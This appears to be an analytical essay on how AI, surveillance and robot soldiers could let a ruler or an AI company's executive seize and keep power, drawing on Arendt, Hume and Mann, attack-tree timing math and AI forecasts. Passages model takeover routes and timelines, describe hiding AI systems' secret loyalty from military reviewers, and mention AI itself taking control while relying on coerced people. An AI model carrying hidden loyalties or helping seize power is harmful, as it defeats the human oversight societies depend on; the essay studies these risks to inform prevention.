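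Still, a currency can survive without gold. People kept using dollars after the United States stopped exchanging them for gold in 1971. A government might likewise last for years with a police force that would disintegrate in a crisis, as long as nobody found out. Arendt thought many powerless regimes had survived because nobody tested them.

The sociologist Michael Mann doubted that power has any single basis. In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), he distinguished four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Weber's definition joins military and political power, but Mann separated them because many states have not controlled all the armed force in their territory. Medieval kings, for example, often depended on their nobles' troops. Mann thought that the importance of each source varied between societies and periods, and that none was always decisive.

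His 1984 essay, *The Autonomous Power of the State*, had also distinguished despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society, from infrastructural power, which is their ability to carry out decisions throughout the country. A queen in *Alice in Wonderland* can order a beheading on a whim, but Mann noted that the victim has to be within reach. Similarly, many emperors could execute any courtier but could hardly find out what a farmer in a distant province earned, let alone tax it accurately.

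AI surveillance and lockout mainly increase infrastructural power, and neither requires robots. Robots could increase both infrastructural and despotic power. A ruler could use them to make an arrest that human police would refuse to make, and to do so in a village that has no police.

### Arendt on robot soldiers

Arendt defined power as a group's ability to act together, and she rejected the assumption that violence is simply an extreme form of it. Power lasts only while the group holds together, so a president has power only because many people are willing to act in the president's name. In its most extreme form, everyone acts against one person. Violence depends on tools instead of numbers, so in the extreme case one person can use it against everyone, but only with weapons.

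She thought violence could always destroy power. Soldiers who are willing to shoot can break up any peaceful crowd, and she expected that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she thought violence could never create power. A gunman can force a shopkeeper to open the till, but he can't get the shopkeeper to defend him when he is in trouble.

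Robot soldiers appear twice in *On Violence*. Early in the book, Arendt lists them among alarming developments in warfare. She cites a 1968 essay by the engineer M. W. Thring, who predicted that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within "a very few years". Nearly six decades later, they have not. Her repetition of the forecast is odd, because a few pages earlier she had criticised experts for treating their guesses about the future as facts.

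Arendt argues that no government has ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She then allows one exception. Robot soldiers would "eliminate the human factor completely", she writes, and could conceivably let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he liked. Only their development could change "this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence". The passage is almost the same in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the argument published in The New York Review of Books.

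She makes the exception mainly because a robot soldier would never refuse to use its weapons. Governments have always had far better weapons than their people, she points out, so further improvements hardly change the chances of a revolution, which depend on whether soldiers use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. During protests in Berkeley in 1969, a member of the National Guard threw down his arms and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more, and the authorities sent him for a psychiatric examination.

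Robots could not give their owner power as Arendt defines it, because the owner would still be acting alone. This is partly a dispute about words, since robots could still drive people off the streets even if Arendt would call that violence rather than power. But she also claims that rule by terror destroys people's ability to act together, including the ability of the ruler's own supporters. She thought that Stalin's successors had relaxed the terror because they realised that it would otherwise paralyse the whole country.

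That was a serious danger for a government that needed engineers to design things and managers to report problems honestly. It would be less serious if AI did both jobs. A ruler with only robot soldiers might control a country that barely functioned. A ruler who wanted more would also need machines to replace much of the workforce.

### Who would look after the machines

Hume's argument depends on people supplying the force. If 10,000 robots obeyed one man, his "bodily force" would reach far, and his subjects would have reason to fear him whether or not anyone believed in his right to rule. The governed would no longer have force on their side just because they outnumbered him. La Boétie's argument has the same weakness, because the robots would give the tyrant thousands of eyes and hands that did not belong to his subjects.

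The usual reply is that someone still has to build, program and repair the robots. Today's uncrewed aircraft need many people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Many of them studied its video, which AI could now do, but others fuelled and repaired the aircraft.

In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz applies Arendt's passage to drones. He accepts that no tyrant could rule entirely alone, but argues that programmers and electricians would find it much easier to justify their work than soldiers and secret agents do. This seems right, because a mechanic who replaces a robot's battery doesn't have to see what the robot does later, and may be able to believe that it only guards a warehouse.

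Refusals by mechanics would also take longer to have any effect. When soldiers refuse to shoot, the crowd gets through the same day. Suppose the mechanics for 10,000 robots go on strike and, without repairs, 1% of the working robots break down each day. After 30 days, about 7,400 would still be working, and the ruler would have had that time to hire other mechanics, bribe the strikers or send robots to their homes. Skilled mechanics could do more damage by secretly sabotaging the robots than by striking, but they would take a much greater risk.

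The people who control the robots' commands are a more immediate danger to the ruler. If five or six aides can change the software or issue orders in the ruler's name, the ruler has to keep their loyalty, as Hume's sultan had to keep the loyalty of his Mamluks. Hume's argument would then still apply to those aides, even if it no longer applied to the army or the police. It would also apply, in a different way, to robots trained to refuse unlawful orders, since the ruler would have to persuade them that an order was lawful.

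### Which claim would make robots necessary

Robots would be necessary if rulers had to use force all the time against nearly everyone. Human guards could not supply that force, because the ruler would have to coerce them too and would need more guards to watch them. Hobbes's question about the army has no answer if nobody obeys willingly. But the claim that rulers must use constant force against nearly everyone is the least plausible of the three about existing governments. Weber and Arendt both reject it, and even the slave owners Arendt discusses relied on one another's support. It would be true only of someone who wanted to rule without willing followers.

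The claim that rulers need force in reserve is much more plausible, but it doesn't imply that they need robots, because soldiers and police have always provided that force. Iran's forces did so in January 2026, while Bashar al-Assad's army collapsed in 2024. Robots would make the reserve more dependable, which would help a ruler with an army like Assad's much more than one with forces like Iran's.

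That leaves the claim that the side with more force wins when different kinds of power conflict. This is often true but can be misleading, because law and popularity help determine which side has more force. In Guatemala in 1993, the judges' ruling helped turn the army against the president.

A robot army that obeyed only the president would have made the ruling irrelevant. A leader therefore needs robots if human soldiers would take the other side in such a conflict and the leader cannot change their minds. A popular president who has already replaced the judges may never have that problem, but an AI company's chief executive would have it immediately, because soldiers have no duty to obey a company executive.

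## When robots would set the date

A president whose soldiers would side with the courts could use robots instead. But recruiting different soldiers or replacing the judges might also work, and either might happen sooner. Concentrating power would therefore have to wait for robots only if neither alternative came first.

Each route to power has several requirements, and a route is ready when its slowest requirement is ready. Power concentration becomes possible when the first route is ready. The earliest date is therefore:

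minimum over all routes of (maximum over each route's requirements)

*Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) uses the same rule to find the fastest way to attack a system. In its example, bank robbers have to break in, open the safe and escape. Breaking in takes 1 unit of time and escaping takes 0.2. The robbers can cut the safe open in 0.67, or they can unlock it with a key, which takes 0.5 to find, and a combination, which takes 1 to get. They can look for both at once, so unlocking takes 1. Cutting is faster, so the quickest robbery takes 1 + 0.67 + 0.2 = 1.87. The times are added because the robbers have to break in before they can open the safe, and open it before they can escape with the money. The times for a plotter's requirements add up in the same way if one can't begin until another is finished.

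### An example with invented dates

Suppose robots that can replace soldiers and police arrive in 2035. A ruler could also use a cadre, which requires both AI that can monitor the guards and a recruited force. If the AI is ready in 2028 and the force in 2030, power concentration becomes possible in 2030, five years before the robots arrive.

If the ruler wants to remove every human enforcer, only the robot route qualifies, so the date is 2035. The table shows both dates if robots arrive earlier or later.

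| Robots arrive | Cadre ready | Power concentration possible | Possible without human enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2030 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2035 | 2030 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2032 | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 |

The cadre would be ready in 2030, so robots arriving in 2032 would not change when a ruler could take power. Robots arriving in 2029 would bring the date forward by a year, and a five-year delay in their arrival would put the takeover back only to 2030. By the five-year test, robots due in 2035 are not a binding constraint on taking power, but they are a binding constraint on ruling without human enforcers.

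The effect of monitoring AI on the 2030 date depends on whether recruiting guards has to wait for it. If the ruler can recruit guards before the software is ready, the software could arrive two years late without delaying the takeover. But if the ruler will recruit only people the software has vetted, and recruiting takes two years, each year's delay in the software delays the takeover by a year.

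A ruler could also rely on a mixture of people and machines. If armed drones could patrol the streets, the ruler might need only half as many guards, and this smaller force might be ready in 2029. Limited robots could therefore make power concentration possible sooner, even if robots that could fully replace soldiers were still years away.

The dates also depend on the plotter. If an AI company's chief executive could never secretly recruit a loyal force, the cadre route would never be ready, and with no other route available, the executive would have to wait until 2035.

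### Adding probabilities

The rule gives the first date on which someone could take power, but nobody may try, and an attempt may fail. Suppose the cadre route has a 30% chance of producing a takeover in 2030 and no chance after that. The robot route has a 50% chance as soon as robots arrive. If the two chances are independent and robots arrive in 2035, the chance of a takeover by the end of 2039 is:

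1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65%

If robots arrive in 2040 instead, the chance by the end of 2039 is 30%. The earliest possible date is still 2030, but the delay more than halves the risk during the 2030s.

Some of that risk is only postponed. Once robots arrive in 2040, the total returns to 65% unless people have used the extra five years to prepare. For example, if new rules about who commands military robots cut the robot route's chance from 50% to 20%, the total would be 44%.

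The two routes may not be independent, because strong courts and a free press would make both less likely to work. In the extreme case, the robot route would work in every country where the cadre route would have worked, plus some others. The total risk with robots would then be 50%, and delaying robots would reduce the risk during the 2030s by 20 percentage points instead of 35.

Robots might also increase the number of attempts to seize power. Forethought suggests that many people would try only if they found themselves with a clear opportunity. Someone who would never spend years recruiting a private guard might be tempted to try if they already had a robot army that obeyed them.

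### What each route is waiting for

Faster AI progress would speed up some requirements much more than others.

| Route | Likely slowest requirement | Effect of faster AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance-guided force or well-paid cadre | Loyal people | Better monitoring, but little help in winning people's trust |
| Cutting off power or communications | Lasting control of the equipment | Faster hacking, but people may still have to guard the sites |
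| Lockout | Digitised payments and identity | Small, since this depends mostly on governments, banks and habits |
| Decisive weapons | A lead in AI | Could widen the lead or help rivals catch up |
| Offices and persuasion | A legal office, and time to remove its limits | Better campaigns and legal work, but the same election dates |
| Robot force | Capable robots that the plotter controls | Faster design and better control, but factories still take time |

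A government can recruit armed people quickly. The recent growth of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, is a useful benchmark, though it is not evidence of a plan to seize power. ICE had more than 22,000 officers and agents by January 2026, up from 10,000 a year earlier, according to official figures in Government Executive (2026). It passed its hiring goal for the year in four months, after Congress provided $8 billion and the government cut training from six months to about six weeks. But the academy's graduation rate fell steeply as recruitment accelerated, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

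That roughly matches the 20,000 guards in the earlier payroll example. But ICE's recruits joined a lawful agency to do a job Congress had funded. The figures don't show how many of them would obey an order to close Congress. A head of state would probably need much longer to find people who would obey such an order than to hire the same number.

A leader who takes office legally can take even longer to gain unchecked power. Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela is the best case study of the whole process. Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. Bukele moved much faster in El Salvador, replacing the top judges about two years after he took office. AI could help a leader win an election and write the new laws, but they may still have to wait for the next election.

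Digitised payments depend very little on AI. Better language models will do little to change how often people in the euro area pay in cash.

A lead in AI, by contrast, depends on how good everyone else's AI is. Forethought gives several reasons to expect leads to grow. Rising costs will probably leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining projects. The leader could also buy more chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up its own development.

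But Davidson thought it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could take power with exclusive access to the best AI and no loyal military systems. The most obvious use of that access would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army. If so, the leader would still have to wait for the military to deploy them.

Davidson also thinks a president with a loyal robot army would not need brilliant strategic advice, because the plan would be obvious. As with human troops, it could be enough for a tenth of the robots to be loyal if the rest did nothing. Seizing power with robots could therefore become possible long before they had replaced a whole army.

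A chief executive would also have to hide the robots' loyalty. A military would probably use hundreds of different AI systems, and the company would have to make enough of them obey it without the military's own reviewers noticing. Someone might also test a stored copy of the company's model years later with a better method and discover the loyalty. Hiding it could take an executive longer than building the robots.

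### Where current forecasts fit

Several of the requirements that depend on AI could be met very soon. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its predictions much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

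Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the group's methods all point to a superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

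Reading guards' messages, planning arrests and drafting orders to banks are white-collar work. If the forecast is right, AI may be able to do this work by about 2028. The date of a takeover will then depend mainly on loyal people, legal offices and payment systems, which even faster AI progress would hardly affect. A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

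Forecasts for physical work vary far more. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine Asterisk about when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks AI will probably reach this point within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

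Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the AI that controls them, in which case better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, short working lives and expensive repairs. He points to pavement delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't. He expects machines to do 99% of many jobs and a person to do the rest on site, such as in a Chilean mine or up a telephone pole. Lee also doubts that AI could easily learn the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

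Their question requires robots to do more than replace soldiers and police. A ruler with robot police could still depend on human miners and chip-makers, so robot enforcers could arrive well before either of their dates. Limited factory capacity would add further delay. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that converted car factories might reach about a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. Even at 1.5 million a year, 20,000 robot guards would be less than 2% of a year's production.

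Robots are more likely to determine when someone takes power if they arrive soon. Suppose monitoring AI is ready in 2028 and a ruler needs another five years to assemble a loyal human force, which would make it possible to take power in 2033. If Cotra is right about the pace of robotics, robot enforcers might arrive before then and let the ruler take power sooner. If Lee is right, they could arrive decades later, and a ruler with any other workable route would not wait for them.

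### Taking power with people and replacing them later

A ruler could take power with human soldiers, then replace them with robots once the robots were good enough, which is the sequence Forethought fears.

The economy may change in the same order. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to direct human workers first and fully autonomous robot factories to come later. Lee likewise thinks AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and he thinks running a society this way would take tens of millions of people. Guards directed this way could also stop following orders.

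Coefficient Giving cites Cotra for the claim that AI systems could not take over durably until they could sustain themselves, but in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI might keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. In the debate with Lee, she adds that if AI needed only a few thousand people, it might get by with those it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. A human ruler could do the same, with the advantage of having places in the new regime to offer them.

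How long such a ruler lasted could depend heavily on robots. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small group takes power in 2030 and has a 10% chance of losing it in each year that it relies on human enforcers. Once it has robots, the chance falls to 1% a year.

| Robots arrive | Chance of keeping power until then | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 59% | About 62 years |
| 2040 | 35% | About 40 years |
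| Never | – | About 9 years |

The five-year delay does not affect the takeover in 2030, but it adds five years in which soldiers could change sides. The delay also cuts the regime's average length by about a third, and the guards might shorten it further by rebelling before their replacements arrive.

The effect would be smaller for a government whose human enforcers were already as dependable as Iran's. If a regime had a 2% chance of losing power each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting until robots arrived in 2035 and an 82% chance of lasting until 2040.
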